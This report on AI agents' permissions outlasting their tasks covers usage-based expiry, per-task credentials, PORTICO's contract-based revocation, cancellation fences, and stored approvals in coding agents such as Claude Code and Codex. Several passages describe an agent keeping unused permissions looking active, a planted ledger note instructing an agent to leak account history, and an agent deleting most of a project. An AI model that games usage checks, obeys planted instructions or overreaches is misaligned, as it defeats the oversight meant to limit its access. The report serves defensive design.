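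AI agents may also use permissions just because they have them. An agent looking for a missing document might search every folder it can open, and each search would count as a use. In Google Cloud, checking whether an account has certain permissions counts as using all of them, so an agent that ran this check at the start of every session would keep them all looking used. AWS counts refused requests when it records which services are used, so an agent could make a service look necessary without getting anything from it.

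An intruder can keep a permission from expiring in the same way. Suppose a test application has been idle for six months and AWS has reported its permission as unused. If an intruder then starts using the permission, Security Hub will close the report within about a day, so the permission will drop off the administrator's list when it has just become dangerous.

The first use of a permission after a long gap should trigger a question to the owner, who can say whether it was for an annual job. Netflix similarly alerts its security team when anyone calls an Amazon service the company doesn't normally use. Intruders often try many requests to find out what a stolen credential can do, so they are likely to set off such an alert. According to tl;dr sec, the method has quickly stopped outside researchers looking for security flaws.

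If an intruder tries to use a disabled permission, the request fails and leaves a record, which gives an early warning. But software that restores permissions after any failed request would give the intruder access. Repokid's automatic restoration could carry this risk if it can't distinguish an attack from an application's normal work. A person should decide whether to restore powerful permissions.

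### The invoice agent's record

Suppose the wholesaler's finance staff handle all new payments themselves from June, but the agent keeps running. It marked its last invoice as paid on 29 May. With a 90-day window, the software flags the agent's write access on 27 August and notifies IT and the manager's successor. Nobody objects, so a week later, on 3 September, the software disables the write access.

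The successor no longer has to find out in advance whether the year-end accounts depend on the access. IT can keep the settings until the end of January, then delete them if the accounts close normally. If the accounts fail to close, IT can restore the access in minutes.

This works only if the accounting system records reading and writing separately. If it records only that the agent's account was active, and the agent still opens the list of unpaid invoices each morning, the write access will never look unused. The remembered approval for sending reminders also needs its own record, which only the agent's software can keep.

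The rule also fails to end the agent's access to the mailbox, because the agent still checks for new mail every ten minutes. The software could compare those checks with the number of invoices the agent has marked as paid, which has been zero since May. That would suggest the agent's work is over, although an active project could also go a month without payments. To tell the difference, the software would need a record that the project had closed.

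## Ending a permission when the task ends or the agent changes

If closing a project in the wholesaler's project tracker also sent a signal to the accounting system, the invoice agent's write access could end the same day. Expiry dates and usage records are less direct, because people have to infer from them that the work is over.

No single token lifetime suits a task whose length varies from day to day, even one that fits within a morning. Suppose the invoice agent usually needs 12 minutes to match the day's payments and gets a token that lasts an hour. The token then stays valid for 48 minutes after the agent has finished, or 80% of its lifetime. At the end of the month the same job takes 75 minutes, so the token expires with a fifth of the work still to do.

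Surapani and colleagues call the general problem *authorization decay*. It occurs when a valid permission becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. This can happen because the task is complete, the user has changed the instructions, the data has become more sensitive, or someone has corrupted the material the agent works from. An action that was valid as the first step of a task may therefore be invalid as the fiftieth, even if the token has hours left. They suggest tracking the state of the task and the number of actions so far, as well as the time. For example, if the backlog contains 400 invoices, the permission to mark invoices as paid could end after 400 uses.

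### Credentials for a single task

Another remedy is to issue a new credential for each task. *The Agent Access Model*, a post by Silverlock on Cloudflare's blog, describes one such design. An approved template lists what an agent may do in a certain type of task. When a task starts, software takes the template's permissions and leaves out any that the person or service behind the task doesn't have. The agent gets a credential for the rest, and it expires no later than the end of the task. The software can renew the credential, but not beyond the task's maximum length, and the agent can get further permissions only in a new task.

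Silverlock's main example resembles the invoice agent. Every night, an agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It has ten minutes to do this, and it may also contact the processor's support desk about certain problems. When the report arrives, the software removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk before handing the report over. The agent can then read the report and the ledgers and post its summary. If someone has planted a note in a ledger telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case, the agent can't do so because it no longer has access to the support desk.

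A ten-minute limit alone would not have stopped this, because the ten minutes weren't up. Access to the support desk became dangerous once the agent had confidential data it could send there, so the design ends that access when the agent receives the data.

Although the credentials expire every night, the template can last for years. At the wholesaler, a scheduler could start the invoice agent every morning under a template from March, and each run in September would still get a fresh credential. Silverlock proposes regular reviews to find permissions that have gone unused over many runs, but these wouldn't catch the invoice agent's mailbox access, which it still uses, so the template itself has to end with the project.

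A permission can end with its project only if somebody records that the project is over. If the manager has to close the project in the tracker before moving to another department, the manager can forget. A final expiry date limits how long the permission then lasts. Suppose a company sets that date 30 days after each project's planned end, to allow for delays, and every project finishes on time. With the date alone, each permission outlasts its project by 30 days. If closing a project also ends its permissions, and staff close four projects out of five promptly, the average falls to six days. Without the date, the fifth project's permissions would never end.

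### A file needed for only part of a task

A permission can also outlast its purpose while the task continues. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tests a program called PORTICO that removes a coding agent's temporary permissions when the agent no longer needs them. PORTICO sits between the agent and its tools and checks each action. Before the task starts, somebody writes a *contract* that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never do, and which events end a temporary permission.

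In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a new timeout setting over from one program file to another:

1. At the start, the agent can read and change the first file and run its test.
2. The agent tries to read a note about packaging, which has nothing to do with the task. PORTICO refuses.
3. The agent requests access to the second file, which the contract allows it to do.
4. PORTICO grants the request and issues *handles*, which work like numbered tickets for reading and changing that file.
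5. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
6. PORTICO runs the test. The test passes, and under the contract this ends the grant.
7. PORTICO removes the handles from the actions the agent can choose. If the agent tries to use an old handle anyway, PORTICO refuses.

Santos-Grueiro calls the last step revocation, but since nobody has to act, it is a form of expiry.

The event that ends a grant has to come from a source the agent can't fake, such as a test that PORTICO runs, the software that manages the workflow, or a person. The agent can't end the grant by saying it has finished. It also can't reopen a closed grant by asking again, because reopening requires a new event, such as a person's approval or the start of another stage. The agent may still have the file's name in its conversation after the grant closes, but it can't do anything with the file.

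A contract could end the invoice agent's write access when the accounting system's own count of unmatched payments in the backlog reaches zero.

#### Comparison with a system that keeps permissions

To isolate the effect of ending permissions, Santos-Grueiro built a system identical to PORTICO except that it never removed the permissions it granted. In one test, both systems completed the task in all ten runs. The agent then tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended. PORTICO refused every time, and the other system allowed it every time.

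In six further cases, a script used a permission to change a file, then tried to use the permission again after the closing event. PORTICO allowed none of the six forbidden changes, while the other system allowed all six. Tests with a language model, which covered files, version-control data and connections to outside servers, gave the same counts.

These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never removes permissions will let an agent reuse them. They confirm that PORTICO's mechanism works, but they don't show how often an agent would try to use an old permission, because the tests set up the attempts. When Santos-Grueiro ran 14 tasks on real open-source projects, none of the systems did anything forbidden, including one that gave the agent full access.

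The effect of ending permissions on task completion is harder to predict from the design. PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a system that kept the permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and sometimes the agent didn't ask again. Losing about one task in four would be worthwhile only where an old permission could lead to serious damage. The failures are at least easy to notice, because the agent leaves a task unfinished.

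Hiding forbidden actions from the agent seems to matter less than refusing them. Santos-Grueiro also tested a version that showed the agent a broad range of actions but applied the same rules when it chose one. This version let through no forbidden actions either. The agent attempted more forbidden actions than under PORTICO in one set of tests (84 versus 67) but fewer in another (39 versus 48).

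PORTICO also depends on a correct contract. If the contract leaves out a file that the agent needs, the work stops. PORTICO will also grant access to a file that the agent should never have if the contract includes it. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. PORTICO must check every action, so it offers no protection if the agent can reach a file by another route. The controlled tasks had at most ten steps, whereas the invoice project lasts three months.

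### Work already under way

PORTICO's tests handled one request at a time. Santos-Grueiro notes that if requests overlap, the software has to check the permission again immediately before an action takes effect. This check is harder when an agent has already put work in a queue or passed it to other agents.

Suppose an invoice agent's permission to send reminders ends at 5 p.m. on 31 May. At 4 p.m., it queues 40 reminders for the next morning and gives another 20 to a second agent. Switching off the invoice agent doesn't stop any of these reminders. Even if the second agent's permission also expires by 5 p.m., that agent may already have handed its 20 reminders to the mail service.

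Cancelling a job may not stop it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that MCP and A2A, two standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request. A reply accepting the request doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang propose a longer procedure. For the wholesaler's reminders, it would work like this:

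1. A central record marks the permission as ended, so nobody can issue new permissions based on it. This doesn't yet stop the 60 reminders.
2. Every service that could carry out the work sets up a *fence*, a point after which it refuses anything that relies on the old permission. The mail service, for example, sets up its fence at 5:02 p.m.
3. The services account for all the work that was outstanding. If the mail service accepted three reminders before 5:02, it produces a receipt for each, and the other 57 need a recorded ending too.
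4. Once the account is complete, software certifies that the old permission can't cause any further action.

Asking each service if it has any work left can miss a reminder in transit. The queue could report that it was empty just after passing on the reminder, and the mail service could report the same just before receiving it. Zhu and Wang therefore give each handover a unique identifier. The records must show that the sender sent it once and that it then ended in exactly one way: the receiver accepted it, a fence stopped it, or it expired.

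Shared agents complicate this further. If the second agent also works for the sales department, shutting it down would interrupt valid work, but leaving it running could let it finish the reminders under the old permission. Zhu and Wang let an agent continue a piece of work only if the software explicitly switches that work to another current permission. The new permission has to be sufficient by itself and can't widen the work.

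The procedure has three possible results: the permission has ended everywhere, it has not, or nobody can tell. If a service doesn't respond or can't list the work it holds, the result stays undetermined no matter how long the company waits. A company that uses a mail provider without fences and receipts might never get the certificate.

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on a local system with no outside services. In the most informative cases, a program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway. The program succeeded in both cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case where the central record had ended the permission but there was no fence. It failed in both cases with the record and a fence together. All 17 test cases came out as expected, but a company can learn little from them about how a real mail or payment provider would behave.

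Like any other way of ending a grant, the procedure can't undo actions already taken. If one of the three reminders sent before the fence was a mistake, the wholesaler would have to write to the customer.

### When the agent changes

An agent can change while its task continues. Its supplier may replace the model, staff may add a tool, or the agent may save new instructions in its memory. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) asks when a permission should survive such a change, and proposes two limits that a person sets when granting it.

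The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change after which the grant stays in force. If any other kind of change occurs, monitoring software suspends the grant before the agent's next action that needs it, even if that action would be harmless. The *effect ceiling* is the set of everything the agent could ever do under the grant. Below the ceiling, software may remove permissions at any time and may add some if there is good evidence for doing so. Only a person can replace the ceiling, by issuing a new grant.

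If B is the ceiling and P′ is the set of permissions that the software proposes at a given moment, the agent gets

P = P′ ∩ B,

which means only those proposed permissions that are also in the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang then show that the agent can't exceed the ceiling, however it changes:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. The proof requires monitoring software outside the agent's control to check every action. Any agents that help with the work must also stay within a ceiling set by a person. The most difficult condition is that an action never does more than the request describes. Suppose the maker of the accounting software changes "mark as paid" so that it also emails the customer. The request looks the same but now has an extra effect, so the ceiling no longer offers full protection.

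Some companies give agents more freedom as they prove reliable. Zhang and Zhang accept this below the ceiling but object to raising the ceiling because of a good record, since the agent may have produced that record. An agent that has matched thousands of payments correctly may still be easy to deceive with a malicious email.

They list six kinds of change, some of which overlap. The table applies each to the invoice agent.

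| Kind of change | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The supplier replaces the model | Test the agent again and continue only if the envelope allows the change |
| Tools and access | The accounting system adds a refund function | Work out again what the agent can do, then narrow its access or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | The agent starts to use a helper agent | Give the helper less access, tied to its part of the work |
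| Stage of the task | The agent moves from drafting reminders to sending them | Require permission for the new stage |
| Trusted information | The agent saves text from a customer's email as a lasting instruction | Record where it came from and review it before any serious action |
| Safeguards | Someone switches off the approval step | Stop until someone outside the agent's control has dealt with it |

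Moving to a new stage can make an old grant unsuitable even if the agent has not changed. A rule that ended the grant only when the agent's tools changed would miss this, as well as a new model. But ending the grant after any change would suspend an agent whenever it added a note to its memory.

Zhang and Zhang present a formal model but haven't measured how it performs. They suggest that researchers put agents through controlled changes and count how often old grants persist, harmless changes interrupt the work, and users have to approve the agent again. They acknowledge that the ceiling is hard to choose, because a high one gives little protection and a low one stops useful work.

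### When the evidence no longer applies

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes basing an agent's permissions on evidence that it is fit for the work. When that evidence no longer applies, software recalculates the permissions.

In Shajari's example, a trading agent has passed its tests under certain assumptions about the market. If a severe disruption follows, the test results are still accurate but no longer apply, even though the agent has not changed. The software might then restrict the agent to smaller trades, require a person's approval, or allow it only to make recommendations. New evidence could later restore its permissions, up to a ceiling set by the person or organisation that authorises the agent.

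Each time the permissions change, they get a new version number, which Shajari calls an *epoch*. Suppose the software approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, the agent's trading limit falls and the epoch becomes 42. A final check rejects the order as stale, and the agent needs a new approval under the lower limit. Epochs, like Zhu and Wang's fences, deal with actions that software approves before a change but carries out afterwards. Both designs must check the action at the point where it takes effect.

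Shajari's approach and Zhang and Zhang's both keep a ceiling that the agent's performance can't raise. Zhang and Zhang's envelope requires somebody to decide in advance which kinds of change will leave the grant in force, and any other change suspends the whole grant. In Shajari's design, somebody has to record the conditions under which each piece of evidence applies. The software can then remove only some of the permissions, and can respond to events that don't involve the agent, such as a market crash.

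This flexibility creates more opportunities for mistakes. If nobody recorded that a test result depended on calm markets, the agent would keep the same permissions in a market crash. Shajari tested the design in prepared trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The software rejected stale orders as intended, but the tests don't show that it would choose suitable permissions for other kinds of work.

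### The invoice agent after a model upgrade

Suppose the wholesaler tested the invoice agent in February on 200 old payments, and the agent matched all of them correctly. On 10 April the supplier replaces the model, but the agent keeps the same account, tools and permissions.

Under Zhang and Zhang's rules, the agent continues if the envelope from 1 March allows new versions of the same supplier's model. If the envelope allows only the version that the wholesaler tested, the write access stops before the next invoice. The wholesaler could also require the new model to pass the same test before the grant carries over.

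The ceiling on the agent's permissions limits the damage if the new model behaves badly. If the ceiling lists only reading the mailbox, marking invoices as paid and sending reminders, the agent can't issue refunds, even if the accounting software later gains a refund function.

Under Shajari's design, the February test no longer supports the agent's permission to work alone, because it tested a different model. The agent might still read mail and suggest matches, with a member of staff confirming each one. If the old model had left approved matches in a queue, the accounting system would reject them until someone approved them again. Once the new model passed the test, the agent could mark invoices by itself again.

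The test gives only limited assurance. If the new model makes no mistakes on 200 payments, the wholesaler can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar payments is below about 3/200, or 1.5%. The model could still make up to 90 errors in a backlog of 6,000 payments. The test also wouldn't show how the model reacts to an email written to deceive it.

Both designs work only if the wholesaler finds out about the upgrade. If the supplier replaces the model but keeps its name, software that checks only the name won't detect the change.

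They also don't necessarily end the agent's access when the project is over. If the upgrade comes on 10 July and the envelope allows it, the agent keeps its write access. In Shajari's design, the new model could pass its test in July and regain a permission that nobody has needed since May, because the test measures accuracy, not whether the company still needs the work. To prevent this, the wholesaler would have to make an open project a condition of the permission. An upgrade might still end the access by chance, if it suspends the grant and nobody asks for it back.

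### What companies can use now

Companies can already issue short-lived credentials for single tasks. Silverlock identifies two published OAuth standards that help. One lets software exchange a broad credential for a narrower one, and the other makes a stolen token useless without a separate key. According to Surapani and colleagues, large cloud providers also let companies restrict the types of tools an agent may call, but not based on the task. More ambitious ideas are less developed.

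| Idea | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Templates for tasks, and permissions that end after the agent receives sensitive data | Silverlock | A reference design, which existing standards cover only in part |
| Temporary permissions that end during a task | Santos-Grueiro | A research prototype, with a public tool for trying it out |
| Fences and a full account of outstanding work | Zhu and Wang | A local prototype that uses no outside services |
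| A transition envelope and a fixed ceiling | Zhang and Zhang | A formal model |
| Permissions based on evidence that still applies | Shajari | A prototype for trading with a simulated broker |

The wholesaler could end the agent's leftover write access without any of these. A short script could disable the agent's account in the accounting system when somebody closes the project in the tracker, or on 30 June if the project is still open. The script would not remove the remembered approval for sending reminders, because the agent's own software stores it.

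## Approvals that coding agents remember

Remembered approvals like the invoice agent's are common in coding agents, which write programs and run commands on a developer's computer. Some companies that make these agents have published how the approvals work.

### From a click to a stored rule

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. To check its work, the agent tries to run the project's tests with the command "npm test". Anthropic describes what happens next:

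1. Question: Claude Code shows the command with the description "Run the test suite" and asks whether to proceed.
2. Choice: the developer can agree once, choose "don't ask again for: npm test \*", hand such decisions to an automatic checker, or refuse.
3. Storage: if the developer chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code adds a rule to a settings file in the project's main folder.
4. Match: in a later session, perhaps months afterwards, the agent tries to run the tests again. Claude Code compares the text of the command with its rules, finds a match and runs the command without a question.

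The asterisk is a wildcard, so the rule also covers "npm test" followed by options the developer has never seen. Claude Code splits a combined command into parts and checks each one, so the rule doesn't let the agent add a deletion command to the test command. Approving a combined command with a single click can store up to five rules.

In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a user who blogs as haddley describes choosing "don't ask again" for a command that starts PowerShell, a program that runs other commands. Claude Code stored a short rule, "pwsh:\*", which matches every command that starts PowerShell, whatever PowerShell then does. The rule doesn't record when haddley agreed or for what task.

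### What each product stores

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted area that limits which files and networks they can reach. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a stored approval lets every command that starts a certain way run outside the sandbox without asking the user. Codex keeps these approvals in the user's home folder, not in the project, so an approval given in one project also applies in the others.

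*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight coding agents and found that they differ widely in how much a stored approval covers and how long it lasts. In some, an approval stays in force in later tasks and sessions, so the agent skips questions it would otherwise have to ask.

| Agent | What a stored approval covers | How long it lasts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
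| Claude Code, shell commands | Commands that match a pattern, such as "npm test \*" | Indefinitely, in one project | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, changes to files | Further changes to files | Until the session ends | Anthropic |
| Codex | Commands with the same beginning | Indefinitely, in all the user's projects | OpenAI |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Every command that runs the same program | Beyond the session | Zhang and colleagues |
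| Goose | The whole tool | Beyond the session | Zhang and colleagues |
| OpenCode | One exact command | Beyond the session, in one project | Zhang and colleagues |

Suppose a developer approves "git commit", which saves a version of the code on her own computer. In Gemini CLI, the approval would cover every other git command too, including "git push", which sends the code to a server. In Goose, it would cover any command the agent runs through the same tool, so the agent could also delete files. In OpenCode, it would cover only that exact command, so the agent would have to ask again if the next commit had a different message.

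Users of GitHub's agent Copilot CLI can also approve an action once or give broader permission for a session or longer, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Agent Do It?*.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a way to put an end date in a rule. A Codex rule has five fields: the beginning of the command, the decision, an optional reason, and two lists of examples for testing the rule. A developer could write "only until 31 May" as the reason, but Codex would still apply the rule in June. A company that uses Claude Code could build its own end dates with a *hook*, a small program that runs before each action and can make Claude Code ask for approval, but it would have to keep the dates in a separate list.

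Removing a rule is easier in Claude Code than in Codex. In Claude Code, the command "/permissions" lists every rule and the file it comes from, and deleting a rule there takes effect from the agent's next action. In Codex, the user can edit the rules file and restart the program. OpenAI also provides a command that shows which rules match a given command, but it only helps a user who already suspects a particular rule.

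*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. It concludes that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals keep widening what an agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again. This is a fair description of permanent rules, which stay until somebody remembers to remove them, but it is too harsh on session approvals, which end with the session.

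### What the rule leaves out

When the developer approved "npm test", she knew what the project's tests did, but the rule stores only the text of the command. "npm test" runs whatever the project's settings list under "test", and a colleague might later change that entry to empty a database before running the tests. The text would still match, so Claude Code would run the command without prompting for approval.

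The environment can change even if the project's files don't. Tests that are safe to run while a laptop is connected to a practice database might destroy data after somebody connects the laptop to the live one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, the agent's software checked a command's text but missed what the command would do. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains at that moment.

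A narrow request can produce a broad rule. In one case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex wrote a short script for this and offered the option "don't ask again for sed -i". The command "sed -i" edits files in place, so a rule for everything that starts with it would cover other files and other changes, although the user had agreed to change only one word.

Asking about the original command might not have revealed these dangers either, but someone who is asked can at least check what has changed since the last time.

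### Why developers choose lasting approvals

People let coding agents remember approvals mainly for convenience. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work, then surveyed 115 more. One interviewee said that checking requests defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

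Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure of 93% for the share of Claude Code's questions that users approve. For a developer who approves at that rate, "always allow" can save 93 clicks out of 100, but it can also remove the chance to refuse the other seven. A long series of approvals doesn't show that the developer wants the action to be automatic, since she may have been tired or close to a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns what to allow from past clicks.

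Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some of the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

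Knowing about the risks evidently wasn't enough to make developers careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though hearing about problems probably doesn't make people careless.

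Many users go further and let the agent do everything without asking. In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, about 20% of new users' sessions use full automatic approval, compared with over 40% of experienced users' sessions. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them have apparently stopped approving each step and watch the work instead, which is a reasonable way to supervise an agent as long as they keep watching.

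Zhong and colleagues count automatic approval as a cause in 80 of their 290 reports, or 28%. That share is between Anthropic's two figures for how common automatic approval is, so the reports don't show that automatic approval makes accidents more likely. The comparison is rough, because only 97 of the reports concern Claude Code, and people who report an accident may not mention their settings. The 80 cases are also only indirect evidence about remembered approvals, because they involve a mode that allows every action rather than a stored rule for one command.

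One of the reports comes closer to showing an approval that outlasted its purpose. A user of Cursor, the agent in the PocketOS case, turned off its deletion protection to let it clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. If the clean-up had finished by then, a setting that turned the protection back on when it ended would have prevented the loss.

### Remedies and their cost in questions

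An invented example shows how many questions each remedy would add. An agent runs a project's tests 20 times per session, with two sessions a day and 20 working days a month, for a total of 800 runs in 40 sessions. The agent writes the test command in eight ways, for example to test different parts of the program, and somebody changes the project's test settings five times during the month.

| How the developer approves the tests | Questions in the month | How long the approval can outlast the work |
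|---|---|---|
| Each time | 800 | Not at all |
| Once per session | 40 | Until the session ends |
| Each exact command, permanently | 8 | No limit |
| All commands that begin "npm test", again after each change of settings | 6 | No limit if the settings stay the same |
| All commands that begin "npm test", for a week at a time | 4 | Up to a week |
| All commands that begin "npm test", permanently | 1 | No limit |

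Session approvals expire soonest, but the developer spends more time granting them as the number of commands grows. If the agent needs 25 different commands in every session, she gets 1,000 approval requests a month, or 50 a day. With approvals that last a week, she gets 100 a month, or five a day. At ten seconds per request, weekly approvals take about 17 minutes a month, while session approvals take almost three hours.

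Asking fewer questions may also be safer. A developer who gets 50 questions a day might switch to full automatic approval, which would remove the protection for every command. Asking more often also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment with 113 people in which a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

#### Narrower rules

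Narrower rules cause little inconvenience when the agent repeats the same few commands. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes some of the company's own rules. One lets Codex view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking for approval, but it doesn't cover the commands for accepting or closing them. If such a rule outlasts its purpose, it lets the agent keep reading things it no longer needs to read, but not change them.

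Claude Code also limits what a broad rule can do. For example, a rule for the search command "find" doesn't cover searches that delete the files they find. Claude Code asks before running one of these searches unless the developer has approved the full command, and it still asks if the command contains an asterisk.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before taking an action in a connected app or tool if its maker has labeled that action as destructive.

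Narrower rules don't protect against changed files, because even a rule that allows only "npm test" lets the agent run whatever test script is in the project's settings that day.

#### End dates

Weekly expiry would add only three questions a month to the example and would remove a finished project's approvals within a week, without anyone having to open a list. It wouldn't protect against a change on the second day.

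An approval could also expire just before the weekend, when nobody is there to renew it. An agent working overnight would then stop until the morning, so it would be better to show the developer a list of expiring approvals on Friday afternoon. A company could instead have the approval expire when the project ends rather than on a set date, much as PORTICO ties permissions to events within a task.

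#### A new question when something changes

The main difficulty with this remedy is deciding which changes matter. The software could store a digital fingerprint of the project's test settings when the developer approves "npm test", and ask again if the settings no longer match it. In the example, this adds five questions a month. But the tests also depend on the program being tested, which the agent is there to change. If the software took a fingerprint of every file in the project, it would ask again after almost every edit, and the number of questions could approach 800 again.

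Fingerprints of a few important files would therefore be a compromise. They would catch a colleague's change to the test settings, but would miss a harmful change inside a test program or a new database connection if its address was stored elsewhere.

Claude Code already asks the developer for approval again when the agent moves to a different folder and runs git there in the same command, even if both steps only read files. Anthropic explains that git can run small programs stored in the new folder. If a project comes with its own list of approvals, Claude Code doesn't apply them until the developer has seen the list and agreed to trust the folder.

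Developers seem willing to accept questions like these. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests. Developers would probably pay more attention to a question that appears only after a change, with a description of what changed, than to an identical question repeated many times a month.

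#### Fewer actions that need approval

Users would need to give fewer approvals if they could undo an agent's changes. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It still requires approval before the agent opens sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. Its rules apply to files and folders, so a stored decision about a file holds whichever command the agent uses to access it.

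Agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks both with and without YoloFS, but needed fewer answers from the user with it. In 11 other tasks, the researchers hid a harmful side effect in a command. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still pending and the user could reject them. These tests covered only files. An email to a customer leaves the computer at once, so the invoice agent would still need permission to send reminders.

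A session approval would not help the wholesaler either, because an agent that runs without a break from March to September may have only one session. An end date of 31 May would not have added any questions for the project manager during the project. From June, the agent's software would have had to ask before sending a reminder. The manager was in another department by then, so the question would probably have gone unanswered and the customers would have received no reminders.

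## Whether renewals and reviews are real decisions

How well expiry dates work depends on whether people think about a renewal request in the few seconds before they click a button. A permission ends if nobody answers the request, but approving it without thinking keeps the permission in force, and a company that renews 90% of its permissions by reflex ends up with far more than it needs. Companies have long asked managers to make similar decisions in *access reviews*, periodic checks in which a responsible person confirms or withdraws existing permissions.

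### How an access review works

Suppose the wholesaler reviews its programs' access every September:

1. Inventory: software lists every permission, including the invoice agent's write access to the accounting system.
2. Reviewer: IT assigns each permission to a named person. The agent's write access goes to the manager's successor.
3. Evidence: she opens her list and sees what the permission is and which account has it.
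4. Decision: she confirms the permission, withdraws it or passes the question to someone who knows more.
5. Removal: if she withdraws it, software or an administrator deletes the write access.
6. Record: the system stores her name, her decision and the date for the auditors.

A review can fail at any of these steps. The inventory would probably omit the remembered approval for sending reminders, because the agent's own software stores it. If removal depends on a message to an administrator who never opens it, the auditors will find that the withdrawn permission still works.

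Reviewers often have little evidence to go on. According to Okta's *Access Certification Helping Reviewers Decide whether to Approve or Revoke Access*, the main list in its product shows the user, an email address and the name of the resource, next to buttons for approving, revoking and reassigning. Companies have been able to add more information since July 2024. Without it, the successor would see the name of the agent's account and the word "Accounting", but nothing about a backlog.

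Reviewers may also not respond. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains that an administrator can choose in advance what happens in that case, including removing the access. With that setting, a review works like an expiry date with a chance to renew. If access instead continues when nobody responds, the review is only a reminder that somebody could revoke it.

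Two widely used security standards require reviews but let organisations decide how often to review programs' accounts. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to review its accounts (AC-2) and the privileges attached to them (an addition to AC-6), both at a frequency the organisation sets. PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a review of people's accounts at least every six months. For programs' accounts, the standard requires periodic reviews at an interval based on the company's risk analysis, and management must acknowledge that the access is still appropriate (requirement 7.2.5.1).

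*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies usually have to hold reviews only once a year, but some hold them every quarter in case too few managers take part and a review fails. In a large organisation, hundreds of reviewers may have to check more than 100,000 permissions, and one review may still be going on when the next begins. If 200 managers share 100,000 permissions, each has 500 to check. At one minute per permission, that is more than eight hours of work outside their main job.

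### Whether reviewers approve everything

Baumer and colleagues cite a case study of an organisation in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they checked. Ten specialists they interviewed estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. If both figures applied to the same organisation, and every revocation was correct, its reviewers would have revoked about one in every 19 excessive permissions.

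That comparison is rough because the 22.8% is an average of guesses about organisations in general. Two of the paper's four authors also work for Nexis, which sells software for access reviews. Even so, the gap is too large for a small error in the estimate to explain.

To measure mistakes directly, Baumer and colleagues ran an experiment in which they already knew which permissions were excessive. They gave 102 students in Germany, most with a background in business computing and IT security, a one-page description of an invented marketing department with three teams. Each student reviewed 160 permissions, of which 80 fitted the description and 80 were excessive.

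The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. They did much better than the reviewers in the case study, but judging by the published averages, a typical student still kept about 19 of the 80 excessive permissions and removed about nine of the 80 legitimate ones. They erred more often towards approval, even though removing a permission could not upset a colleague or stop anyone's work.

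Suppose a manager with the same error rates reviewed 1,000 permissions at a company where 228 were excessive. The manager would correctly remove about 174 and mistakenly remove 89 that people or programs still needed. About a third of the removals would be mistakes, and complaints would start the next day. A manager who rarely removes anything may therefore be acting sensibly on poor information. Pressing managers to remove more permissions would cause more outages unless they also got better evidence and a quick way to restore access.

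#### Answers selected in advance

The experiment also tested whether a preselected answer changes what people do. A third of the students saw "approve" already selected for each permission, a third saw "reject", and a third had to choose for themselves.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Excessive permissions kept, of 80 | Needed permissions removed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 20 | 8 |
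| Approve | 19 minutes | 21 | 7 |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 16 | 13 |

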